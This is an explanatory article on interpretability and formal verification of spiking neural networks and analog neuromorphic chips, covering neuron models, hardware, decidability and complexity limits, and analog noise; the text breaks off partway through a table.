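# Interpretability and Formal Verification of Analog Spiking Systems

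## What is a neuromorphic system, and what does it mean to inspect or verify one?

A neuromorphic system is a computer modelled on the nervous system. It computes with a network of simple units, called model neurons, that signal to one another with brief pulses. Some systems calculate the behaviour of their neurons with digital arithmetic, while others run each neuron as a small analog circuit whose voltage roughly follows the equations of the neuron model. Interpretability means finding out from a system's internal state why it behaves as it does. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system will always, or never, do some particular thing. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) described the verification of pulse-based networks as still in its early stages.

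Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at Manchester, named two principles behind them in an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026). The first is event-driven processing, in which a processor sleeps until a pulse arrives. The second is keeping memory close to computation, as the brain does, whereas a conventional computer moves data back and forth between processor and memory chips. Both save energy. Researchers use these systems for artificial-intelligence tasks and to simulate parts of the brain.

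### Spikes, potentials and the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A spike is a brief all-or-nothing pulse whose only information is when it occurred and which neuron sent it (Rajendran, Sebastian and colleagues, 2019, *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications*). Spikes reach other neurons through synapses. Each synapse has a weight, a number that determines how strongly a spike pushes the receiving neuron and whether it pushes up or down. The receiving neuron accumulates these pushes in a continuous internal variable called the membrane potential. When enough upward pushes arrive close together, the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits its own spike, and the potential drops, which is called the reset.

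Biological neurons do a good deal more than this, and some chips imitate the richer behaviour, but the most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Rajendran and colleagues give it as a differential equation, here with simplified symbols:

C · dV/dt = −G · (V − E) + I(t), with V returning to E once V exceeds the threshold

V is the membrane potential, E its resting value, C the membrane capacitance, G the leak conductance, and I(t) the synaptic input current. The equation describes a leaky capacitor. Without input, V decays exponentially toward E with time constant C/G, so an old spike counts for less than a recent one. A steady current I drives V toward E + I/G, and if that level is above the threshold, the neuron fires repeatedly. The model also simplifies the current by treating it as a sum of pulses, one for each incoming spike, with a fixed shape scaled by the weight.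 In a living synapse, the current also depends on the potential of the receiving cell.

Software and most digital chips advance time in steps. The LIF neuron then becomes

p(t) = g · p(t−1) + w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

where p is the potential, each w is a weight, and each x equals 1 if a spike arrived on that input at step t and 0 if none did. The decay factor g lies between 0 and 1 and does the work of the leak: for a step of length Δt it equals exp(−G·Δt/C). If p(t) reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes, and in the version that Seong and colleagues give, the model then subtracts θ from the potential. Setting g to 1 removes the leak altogether. They verify networks of that leakless kind, because it is easier to train.

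The example neuron has one input of weight 0.9, a decay factor of 0.5 and a threshold θ of 1. Its potential starts at zero, and input spikes arrive at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. The table shows the potential just before any reset under both reset rules, one that subtracts θ and one that returns the potential to rest (0 here), as in the differential equation.

| Step | Input spike | p, if reset subtracts θ | Output | p, if reset returns to 0 | Output |
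|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | none | 0.90 | none |
| 2 | yes | 1.35 | spike | 1.35 | spike |
| 3 | yes | 1.08 | spike | 0.90 | none |
| 4 | no | 0.04 | none | 0.45 | none |
| 5 | yes | 0.92 | none | 1.13 | spike |

At step 1 the potential stays below the threshold. At step 2 half of it remains, the new spike adds 0.9, and the sum crosses the threshold. If the reset subtracts the threshold, an excess of 0.35 remains, and half of that is just enough for the third input spike to push the potential over the threshold again. If the reset returns the potential to zero, the neuron does not fire at step 3 and fires at step 5 instead. Both versions are called LIF in the literature. Here they produce the same number of spikes and the same first spike, but a downstream neuron would receive a different signal from each.

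A spiking neural network (SNN) is a network of neurons that communicate by spikes over time. It needs a convention for turning data into spikes. Rate coding represents a value by the number of spikes. A bright pixel produces many spikes, usually at random times, and the output neuron that spikes most gives the answer. Latency coding represents a value by how early the first spike occurs, so a bright pixel produces a spike sooner than a dark one, and the first output neuron to spike gives the answer.

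A learning rule may also change the synaptic weights while the system runs, which is called plasticity. Rajendran and colleagues describe one such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if its incoming spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron spikes, and weakens if the order is reversed. An inspector's earlier reading of the weights may therefore no longer describe the network.

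### Software, digital chips and mixed-signal chips

An SNN can be purely a program, with no analog parts, that runs on ordinary processors applying the update rule above in a loop. In *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Pehle, Blessing and colleagues (2023) tried their training algorithm on simulated networks of about 100,000 neurons. On the analog chip, the paper's main subject, they trained a network of 120 LIF neurons.

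Digital neuromorphic chips do the same sort of arithmetic on hardware designed for it. They have many small cores, each with memory beside it, and a network that carries every spike as a short message containing its sender's address. The membrane potential is a number in memory, so the neurons and synapses contain nothing analog. Intel's Loihi 2 is one such chip. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, a 2026 paper on simulating a worm's nervous system, still describes it as Intel's recent research processor. SpiNNaker2, the successor to a Manchester design, is closer to a general-purpose computer. Each chip has 153 Arm cores, a type common in mobile phones, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025).

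A digital chip need not be synchronous or deterministic. The chip comparison in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) lists the first Loihi as lacking a global clock and offering optional randomness in its neurons.

In a mixed-signal chip, the neurons and synapses are analog circuits, and digital circuits route the spikes. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits. Each neuron's membrane potential is a physical voltage that changes continuously, about a thousand times faster than in a living neuron, but the synaptic weights are stored as 6-bit digital numbers. Two small processors on the chip can read the voltages through analog-to-digital converters and apply learning rules.

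The DYNAP-SE family runs at the speed of biology so that it can respond directly to natural signals. Its analog circuits work below the voltage at which transistors properly switch on. This saves energy but makes the circuits more prone to device mismatch, the fixed differences that manufacturing leaves between circuits of identical design. *Spatiotemporal Pattern Recognition in Single Mixed-Signal VLSI Neurons with Heterogeneous Dynamic Synapses* (2021) describes the DYNAP-SE chip, which has four cores of 256 neurons, up to 64 incoming connections per neuron, and 25 adjustable analog parameters per core, shared by all the neurons in that core. *DYNAP-SE2* (2023) describes its successor, a platform for prototyping small networks.

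Mixed-signal hardware is also sold commercially. Innatera sells a microcontroller, Pulsar, for always-on sensors, and Synopsys (2026), which supplies Innatera with design software, says that Innatera's architecture includes mixed-signal analog computation. In November 2026, Peddie (2026) reported in *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers* that engineers could order evaluation hardware from the distributor DigiKey, starting in Europe. Pulsar combines its spiking network with an accelerator for conventional neural networks and an ordinary processor, so an auditor would face three different kinds of computation.

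For verification, the important distinction is between the last two classes of chip. Pehle and colleagues describe digital chips as calculating a neuron model, typically in fixed time steps, and analog chips as being a physical neuron model. They add that a digital chip's neurons are relatively straightforward to simulate on a standard computer. Analog chips don't calculate their neurons with a program that could be copied in this way.

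### The machines of late 2026

The largest machines hold billions of model neurons. Darwin Monkey, at Zhejiang University, has the highest count, a figure from its builders that insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) took from the Chinese press. Intel's Hala Point is the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Two SpiNNaker2 installations in the United States are smaller. SpiNNcloud (2025), the vendor, announced one in November 2025 for THOR, a shared research facility. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* describes the other, named Braunfels. EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2* (2026) presents a mixed-signal machine that connects the Heidelberg chips through programmable digital circuits.

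| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Monkey | 960 Darwin 3 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | insideHPC |
| Hala Point | 1,152 Loihi 2 | up to 1.15 billion | up to 128 billion | Intel |
| THOR installation | SpiNNaker2 | over 393 million | not stated | SpiNNcloud |
| Braunfels | SpiNNaker2 | 175 million | not stated | Sandia National Laboratories |
| BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system | up to 24 | about 12,000 | 3 million | EBRAINS |
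| DYNAP-SE2 | 1 | 1,024 | not stated | *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* |

The last two rows are the mixed-signal systems. Hala Point can hold almost a hundred thousand times as many neurons as the BrainScaleS-2 system, which the Heidelberg researchers envisage expanding to at least 120 chips and more than 61,000 neurons. All these figures are capacities, most of them reported by the makers, and a useful network may be far smaller. One network run on Loihi 2, a model of the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and occupied 12 chips.

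### Inspection and proof

White-box inspection means reading a system's internal quantities, here its weights, membrane potentials and spike times, and relating them to what the system does. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. When a spiking neural network runs in software, its internal quantities are easy to read because every variable is in memory and the inspector can stop the program at any step. On a mixed-signal chip, the membrane potentials are voltages that the inspector has to measure. In either case, the readings describe only the runs that the inspector observed.

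Formal verification uses a method of proof to show that every behaviour of a mathematical model satisfies a stated property.

A simple example of formal verification is proving that a silent neuron stays silent without input. The model is a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron in discrete time, with a positive threshold and a decay factor g between 0 and 1. The property is that if the potential starts below the threshold and no spike ever arrives, the neuron never fires. We can prove this by induction. Each step multiplies the potential by g, which cannot increase a positive potential or raise a negative one above zero, so a potential below the threshold at one step is also below it at the next. The proof covers infinitely many steps and starting values, which no finite set of tests could do. For a circuit of several interconnected neurons, we can use a model checker, a program that explores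 a model's state space (all the configurations it can be in) to decide whether a property over time holds.

The proof covers only the model. Suppose the neuron is an analog circuit into which a small stray current I constantly flows. The differential equation implies that its potential approaches E + I/G. If that level is above the threshold, the circuit will fire repeatedly even though no spike has arrived. The induction is still correct, but the model omits the stray current.

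Pehle and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane into three classes, using the same algorithm in simulation and on the BrainScaleS-2 chip, which were meant to agree. Average accuracy was 97.9% in simulation and 96.1% on the chip, even though training on the chip used its recorded spikes and so could compensate for some of its peculiarities. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is modest, and because the two sets of networks were trained separately, we can infer little from it about any single input. Still, a certificate for a simulated network would not apply to the chip without a further argument.

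A more practical property is that small timing changes do not alter the class label. This is a case of local robustness, which means that no allowed small change to a given input changes the output class. For latency coding, Seong and colleagues allow input spikes to move earlier or later in any combination, as long as the shifts add up to no more than a budget of Δ time steps. The label is robust if the same output neuron fires first under every such combination. For rate coding, the budget instead limits how many spikes an adversary may add or delete. Seong and colleagues regard the two budgets as nearly equivalent in meaning, given some assumptions. Because the property is local, a proof for one image of a handwritten digit does not cover other images.

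An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can check whether any allowed shift in the input changes the network's label. The constraints describe the potentials, thresholds and spike times of the whole network, and require that some allowed shift changes the label. Any solution the solver finds is a concrete input on which the network fails. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the label is robust to the allowed shifts.

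Seong and colleagues call this kind of verification sound and complete. A sound method never certifies a false property. Random testing is not sound, because a network may pass on ten thousand shifted inputs and fail on the next. A complete method always reaches the right answer if given enough time. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but not complete. The time required can be a serious obstacle. Seong and colleagues report that an earlier SMT method for rate-coded networks was very hard to apply even at small scales because it required so much computation.

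A third use for proof is in control. Suppose a spiking network reads a motor's speed and sets its voltage, which must stay within a safe range at every moment and from every permitted starting condition. The model must include the motor and its load as well as the network, because the voltage changes the speed, which is the network's next input. The natural method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach from the given starting conditions. If all the voltages in that set are safe, the property holds. However, the computed set is usually larger than the true one, and it may include unsafe voltages that the controller would never produce. Such a method is sound but incomplete, because it can fail to certify a safe controller.

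## Why is it hard to prove anything about spiking dynamics, even in an exact model?

Proofs about a spiking network are difficult even when the model is exact, with no noise, stray currents or mismatch between neurons. Two runs of such a model from the same starting point with the same input are identical, but a proof has to cover every permitted input and every later moment, and spikes make it hard to treat many cases as one.

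### Smooth flow and sudden jumps

A spiking network is a hybrid system, meaning its state changes smoothly most of the time and jumps at certain moments. The standard mathematical model of such a system is a hybrid automaton. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) illustrates the idea with a water tank, where the water level is a continuous variable and the valve position is a discrete one. While the valve stays in one position, the level rises or falls according to a fixed law, called a flow. Switching the valve is a jump, which changes the law. A jump may also give the continuous variables new values.

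A network of LIF neurons fits the description given by Henzinger and colleagues, although they do not discuss neurons. Its continuous variables are the membrane potentials. If each incoming spike changes a neuron's potential instantly, a neuron that reaches its threshold causes a jump that returns its own potential to rest and adds a synaptic weight to the potential of every neuron it feeds. Many models also include a refractory period, a short time after a spike when the neuron cannot fire again. This adds a discrete state and a clock for each neuron.

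The flow is easy to analyze because, under a constant input current, the potential approaches E + I/G exponentially. The jumps are harder because their order matters. Suppose neuron A inhibits neuron B and both are close to threshold. If A fires first, its spike lowers B's potential and B stays silent, but if B fires first, both neurons fire. Ten neurons that each fire once can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and a proof must cover every order that the starting conditions allow.

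### How a small shift removes a spike

The effect of a single threshold is easiest to see in discrete time. Take an LIF neuron with a decay factor of 0.9 per step and a threshold of 1. One input spike adds 0.5 to its potential, and a second spike adds 0.55 one step later. When the second spike arrives, the potential is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.00

and the neuron fires. Now move the first input spike one step earlier, so that its contribution decays twice:

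0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.55 = 0.955

The neuron does not fire. The potential has changed by only 0.045, but the output spike has disappeared, and every neuron downstream loses the full weight of that spike, which may stop some of them from firing too. Not every shift removes a spike. If the second input added 0.60 instead of 0.55, the two potentials would be 1.05 and 1.005, and the neuron would fire in both cases. A verifier has to determine whether the shift removes a spike for every neuron at every time step.

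Many verification tools for conventional neural networks rely on the absence of such breaks. They were built for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) for an input x. The graph of this function is two straight pieces that meet at zero, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. If x is known only to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, a tool can replace the graph with the triangle between the graph and the straight line joining its ends. The triangle's height is at most (u − l)/4, so the error shrinks with the range. If the result is too imprecise, the tool splits the range in half and repeats the calculation.

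With a threshold, narrowing the input range does not gradually reduce the uncertainty in the output. In the example, if a tool is given only that the first spike arrives at one of the two times, it can place the potential between 0.955 and 1.00, so the output could be 0 or 1. Narrowing that range to between 0.999 and 1.00 would leave the output just as uncertain. The uncertainty disappears only when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the tool cannot determine the output at k such thresholds, it may have to follow up to 2^k separate cases, or merge them and produce a much looser bound.

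Seong and colleagues likewise point out that most existing methods that approximate a network by simpler shapes assume piecewise-linear activations and are hard to apply to discrete spikes. SMT solvers handle spikes better because they can treat "spike" and "no spike" as logical alternatives. Another difficulty is that the threshold function's derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it, so it doesn't show which small change to the input would alter the output.

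### How many inputs there are

Each added time step also multiplies the number of possible input patterns. With 10 input neurons and 5 time steps, a spike may or may not occur at each of 50 points, so there are 2^50 possible patterns, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that tested a million patterns per second would need about 36 years to test them all.

The number of possible inputs depends heavily on the input code. If every input neuron fires exactly once, as in latency coding, there are only 5^10 patterns, fewer than ten million. Checking only local robustness reduces the numbers further. The table shows how many inputs are within Δ added or deleted spikes under rate coding, or within Δ steps of total shift under latency coding, where all ten spikes start at the middle step.

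| Allowed inputs | Rate coding | Latency coding |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 | 51 | 21 |
| Δ = 2 | 1,276 | 221 |
| Δ = 5 | 2,369,936 | 32,345 |
| every pattern | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 9,765,625 |

Seong and colleagues present this gap as one of their main contributions, because it is the reason they verify networks that use latency coding.

A proof can be easy even when a neuron has many inputs. If all the synapses of a single neuron are excitatory, for instance, extra input spikes can only raise its potential before it first fires, so to prove that it never fires, it is enough to check the one pattern in which every input fires at every step. This check is not enough when some synapses are inhibitory, because an extra spike may then cause an output spike or prevent one.

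### Questions that no program can always answer

So far the inputs have lasted for a fixed number of steps. The basic question about a hybrid system is reachability, or whether the system can ever get from a permitted starting state to a given set of states, such as those in which an alarm neuron fires. Without a time limit, reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case in finite time.

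Henzinger and colleagues looked for the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. They found an algorithm for initialized rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a speed within a fixed interval, such as 1 to 3 centimetres per second. The automaton must also never compare variables that follow different speed limits, and a variable must receive a fresh value whenever its speed limit changes. Removing either of these two restrictions makes the problem undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to an automaton whose other variables are all ordinary clocks is enough to make it undecidable.

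LIF neurons fall outside the decidable class because the rate at which a potential changes depends on the potential itself, and because an incoming spike adds to the potential instead of setting it to a value independent of the old one. This does not show that reachability is undecidable for spiking networks, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy. A proof of undecidability has to be about spiking networks themselves.

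Maass (1996) proved in *Lower Bounds for the Computational Power of Networks of Spiking Neurons* that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a finite spiking network that simulates it. A Turing machine has an unlimited memory tape, but the network has a fixed number of neurons, so Maass stored the tape's contents in the time between two spikes. The network simulates each step of the machine with a fixed number of spikes, however much the tape holds.

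A single number can store a whole tape if its digits encode the tape's symbols. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a paper on conventional networks, uses one such code. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the digits form a fraction in base 4. The tape 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375, and the tape 10 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. If time is measured in milliseconds, a gap of 0.4375 between two spikes stores the tape 01.

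Whether a neuron in a spiking network will ever fire is, in general, undecidable. For any computer program, we can build a spiking network that simulates it and add an output neuron that fires when the program halts. A verifier that could always determine whether this neuron ever fires could also determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The result depends on strong conditions. The neurons are free of noise and can fire at any real-valued time, and the computation may run forever. The response to each excitatory input spike must also include at least a short stretch that rises linearly and another that falls linearly. The simplest LIF model, in which the potential jumps up and then decays exponentially, does not meet this last condition, though Maass relaxes his assumptions later in the paper. The construction also needs very precise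 timing. If the code above uses a unit of one millisecond, two tapes that differ only in their twentieth symbol correspond to gaps that differ by less than two femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond).

Undecidability can arise without spikes. Bournez and colleagues prove that small ReLU networks, at most four units wide and with their output fed back as their next input, can also simulate every Turing machine, and that reachability for them is undecidable without a time limit. Both this result and the spiking one assume an exact real-valued state and unlimited time.

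### Finite precision and finite time

Neither condition holds for a simulation on a digital computer. If each of N neurons stores its potential in b bits, the potentials have at most 2^(b·N) combinations. Without new input, a deterministic network must eventually repeat a state and then loop. A program can therefore answer any reachability question by running the network until a state repeats. Maass notes that a Turing machine with a fixed limit on its tape is only a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states.

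Proving a property of an exact model may take very long because the model can have so many states. One hundred neurons with 8-bit potentials have 2^800 combinations, a number with 241 digits. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows that the problem remains hard for much simpler neurons, which have no stored potential. Each neuron is either on or off and computes its next value from a weighted sum of its inputs one step earlier. The weights come from a small fixed set of integers, and no neuron needs more than six connections. At the start, only the input neuron is on. Deciding whether the output neuron ever turns on is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

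The difficulty here comes from feedback loops, which allow n neurons to pass through as many as 2^n states before they repeat. It doesn't come from the number of inputs, since there is only one run to consider. Sharma and Srivastava derive from this that identifying all the vital neurons in a circuit from its complete wiring diagram is also PSPACE-hard, which limits interpretability. A vital neuron is one whose silencing abolishes a behaviour, and biologists have found such neurons in fruit flies by switching them off.

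Rounding also changes the model. Suppose a digital chip stores potentials and weights in sixteenths and rounds down. In the earlier example, the first input of 0.5 decays to 0.45, which the chip stores as 7/16, and the second weight of 0.55 becomes 8/16. Their sum, 15/16, is below the threshold, so the spike that occurred in exact arithmetic disappears. A proof about either the exact model or this chip would not apply to the other.

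Another way to make the problem easier is to limit how long the network runs. Kwisthout and Donselaar (2020), in *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks*, show that an ordinary computer can simulate one run of a discrete-time LIF network in polynomial time if the network's size and the number of steps are also polynomial. Checking one input is therefore efficient, but checking all of them can be hard, even for conventional networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some permitted input to a ReLU network leads to a given kind of output, even if the network has a single hidden layer and one output. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check once found, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them in general.

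Bournez and colleagues show how the difficulty of deciding reachability for their repeated ReLU network depends on the limit on the number of steps. If the limit is comparable to the size of the problem description, reachability is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, a short description can allow exponentially many steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which makes exponential time unavoidable in the worst case. With no limit, the problem is undecidable. Keeping the network narrow does not prevent this increase in difficulty.

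In continuous time, a deadline alone may not make reachability decidable. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) point out in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* that a hybrid automaton can make any number of jumps within one second if they come closer and closer together. They prove that reachability within a deadline is decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease during a flow, but remains undecidable if variables may both rise and fall. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) classifies the problem as NEXPTIME-complete for the same decidable class, which is the same complexity as for the repeated ReLU network with a binary limit.

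A refractory period prevents unlimited jumps. If no neuron can fire twice within 2 milliseconds, 100 neurons can produce at most 5,100 spikes in a tenth of a second, so a verifier has finitely many spike orders to consider. For each order, it must check whether some starting state produces it, which for straight-line responses means solving linear inequalities. However, the number of orders still grows exponentially or faster with the number of spikes.

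These results are all worst-case, so they rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a particular network may be easy to verify, as the proof for the silent neuron showed. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the remaining hope for efficient methods is to restrict a network's dynamics or parameters.

### Stable to a nudge, unstable to a lost spike

Some spiking networks are also very sensitive to disturbances in a way that standard tests for chaos can miss. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated random networks of up to 100,000 LIF neurons. All the connections were inhibitory, and a constant external current kept the neurons active. In a typical network, each neuron received input from about 1,000 others and fired irregularly, about 10 times per second.

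The first test of stability was to compute the networks' Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast an infinitely small disturbance grows or shrinks. All the exponents were negative except one, which is always zero because it corresponds to shifting the whole run in time. By this test the networks were stable, because tiny disturbances died out. In densely connected networks, they died out about as fast as in a single isolated neuron.

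They then deleted a single spike. The disturbed network diverged exponentially from the undisturbed one, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of input spikes each neuron receives per second. If each neuron has 1,000 inputs, each firing 10 spikes per second, the distance between the two networks grows by a factor of 2.7 every ninth of a millisecond, until they no longer resemble each other in detail.

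Monteforte and Wolf explain the combination with what they call flux tubes. Around each path that the network can follow lies a narrow tube of nearby states. A disturbance that stays inside the tube dies out, and one that leaves it puts the network on a different path. The probability that a disturbance of size ε causes divergence is closely fitted by

P(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/r)

where r is the typical radius of a tube. A disturbance one tenth of this size causes divergence in about 10% of cases, one equal to the radius in 63%, and one three times as large in 95%. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/(√(K·N)·ν), where N is the number of neurons, K the number of inputs per neuron, and ν the average firing rate. A network with four times as many neurons has tubes half as wide.

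The radius also depends on how abruptly a neuron begins its spike. In an LIF neuron the onset is instantaneous. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) finds that the tubes narrow as the onset becomes more gradual and vanish at a critical value.

Proving that a network is stable against tiny disturbances is therefore poor evidence that it is stable against realistic ones. A spike that arrives one time step late is a disturbance of finite size, and an analysis based only on derivatives could classify these networks as stable without detecting the effect of one lost spike. Reachability analysis is also difficult, because a set of starting states that spans several tubes soon splits into pieces that move apart, and any simple shape that encloses them all will include many states that the network never reaches.

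A guarantee about the network's answer may still be possible. In Monteforte and Wolf's simulations, the network made up for the deleted spike with about one extra spike, and the average firing rate returned to normal almost at once. An output that depends only on the average rate of many neurons could therefore stay the same even though almost every spike time has changed, but this does not protect an output that depends on which neuron fires first. The simulated networks were also random, untrained and full of feedback. In a feedforward classifier that runs for a few time steps, a disturbance cannot circulate and has much less time to grow. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017), which develops a theory of how the tubes divide the state space, suggests looking for networks in which a large share of the tubes stays wide enough to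 tolerate noise.

### Could an ideal analog computer do better?

Several researchers have argued that analog computation might remove some mathematical limits. Their argument rests on the Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, a theoretical computer that works like an ordinary one but stores and calculates with exact real numbers. *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that this machine may capture some of what neuromorphic computers can do. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024) suggests that analog computing may make certain problems computable.

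The most detailed case concerns inverse problems, in which a program reconstructs something from measurements, such as an image from the signals of a magnetic resonance scanner. An earlier result showed that no digital computer can run a general solver that handles every inverse problem of a given size with guaranteed accuracy. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, prove that a BSS machine can run such a solver if the problems involve only real numbers. For complex numbers, they have to modify the problem first, for example by accepting an approximate solution. They connect this to certification, because nobody can certify that a neural network reliably solves a problem if no algorithm can. On this view, a certificate that is impossible for a digital system might be possible for an analog one.

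The proof is about an ideal machine whose advantage depends on exact numbers throughout. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that no such device exists and that the BSS model is not suitable for judging current analog hardware. In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) go further, stating that a BSS machine cannot be physically built. They add that real analog circuits lose precision to noise, their surroundings and imperfect components. If noise blurs a one-volt signal by a millivolt, the signal has about a thousand distinguishable levels, or roughly 10 bits. Mixed-signal chips such as BrainScaleS-2 also give up exact numbers by design, because they store weights digitally.

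Inexact inputs are a further obstacle. Boche and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that a BSS machine faces the same limits as a digital computer if it receives only approximations of its inputs. They reply that this assumption leaves out the machine's main strength, the exact handling of real numbers. That is a fair point about the theoretical model, but the assumption holds in practice because a physical device gets its inputs from sensors, which always have some error.

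The same loss of precision weakens Maass's undecidability result, because noise of a millivolt or a microsecond would soon erase a tape stored in the gap between two spikes. But verification is still hard with noise. In *On the computational power of noisy spiking neurons*, Maass shows that even very unreliable spiking neurons can reliably simulate any threshold circuit, a feedforward network of simple on-off units. Deciding whether some input can switch on the output of such a circuit is NP-complete.

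## What does analog hardware add to the difficulty?

In an exact model, every threshold, weight and time constant has a known value. On an analog chip, most of these parameters are physical properties of circuits, and their true values differ from the intended ones. They also vary between neighbouring circuits, between runs of the same circuit, and with temperature. A proof about the chip has to allow for all of these differences.

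### Where the errors come from

The manufacturing differences known as device mismatch have a large effect on chips such as DYNAP-SE, because below the switching voltage a transistor's current depends exponentially on the control voltage. Mendolia, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems*, give the relation as

I = I₀ · exp(κV/U)

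where V is the control voltage, I₀ and κ are properties of the transistor, and U is the thermal voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. If κ is 0.7, an error of 5 millivolts in V changes the current by about 14%. The time constant of a synapse or neuron is inversely proportional to a current of this kind, so it changes by a similar amount.

Krause, van Bavel and colleagues measured the time constants of 256 synapses on one DYNAP-SE core and found 30 ± 4 milliseconds, a spread of 13% (*Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers*, 2021). Quintana, Maryada and colleagues put the typical variation in the chip's parameters generally at 10 to 20% (*A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures*, 2024). Each shared setting therefore produces a distribution of values across the neurons of a core (*Synaptic Delays for Temporal Feature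 Detection in Dynamic Neuromorphic Processors*, 2019). An auditor with a list of the settings would know roughly where each distribution is centred, but not the value for any particular neuron.

BrainScaleS-2 runs its transistors at higher voltages, but it also has mismatch. Before calibration, the same input can affect one neuron up to four times as strongly as another, according to *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Weis, Spilger and colleagues, 2020).

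Temporal noise makes a single circuit respond differently from run to run. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, sent the same twenty spikes, 10 microseconds apart, through one synapse of a BrainScaleS-2 prototype. They changed no settings between trials, but the membrane potential changed differently each time, and the number of output spikes varied over 100 trials. They name three typical causes: the random thermal motion of charge carriers, interference between neighbouring circuits, and analog memory cells that do not hold the neuron's settings perfectly steady. On the first BrainScaleS system, time constants varied by about 10% after calibration. Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, attribute most of this remaining variation to the same kind of memory cell.

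Drift is a slower change in the same circuit. Unstable memory cells can cause it, for instance when charge leaks from a capacitor that stores a setting. Some other analog chips store weights as electrical resistances, which can drift with heat. However, Mendolia and colleagues observed no drift when they repeatedly heated and cooled a test chip, though such cycles are not the same as years of use.

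Temperature affects both the thermal voltage and the transistor's properties. In the same experiment, Mendolia and colleagues kept the control voltages constant and raised the temperature from 5 °C to 45 °C. The firing rate rose from about 0.5 to 25 spikes or bursts per second. The neurons kept the same general type of activity because all their internal currents grew roughly in proportion. A change in temperature would therefore invalidate a proof that such a neuron fires within 100 milliseconds, though perhaps not a proof that it fires regularly.

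Designers can reduce the effect of temperature. DYNAP-SE generates its settings with temperature-compensated circuits. *Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology* (2024) describes a chip that classifies small images of digits and stays within 2% of the accuracy of its software version between 10 °C and 60 °C. The paper still calls temperature sensitivity the main drawback of analog circuits that work below the switching voltage.

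A proof must treat each kind of error differently. Mismatch is fixed, so someone could in principle measure every circuit once and put the results into the model. Temporal noise has no single value, so the model needs either bounds on the noisy quantity or a probability distribution over its values. Drift and temperature changes can make any earlier measurement out of date.

### How an error in the threshold moves a spike

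Consider an LIF neuron that starts at rest and receives a constant drive I. Let the potential at rest be 0 and the intended threshold 1, and let I be the level that the potential would approach if the neuron never fired. The potential then follows

V(t) = I · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

and reaches a threshold θ at

t = τ · ln(I / (I − θ))

With a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds, a drive of 1.2 and a threshold of 1, the first spike comes at 20 · ln 6 = 35.8 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if the threshold is wrong, for this drive and for one ten times as strong.

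| Actual threshold | First spike, drive 1.2 | First spike, drive 12 |
|---|---|---|
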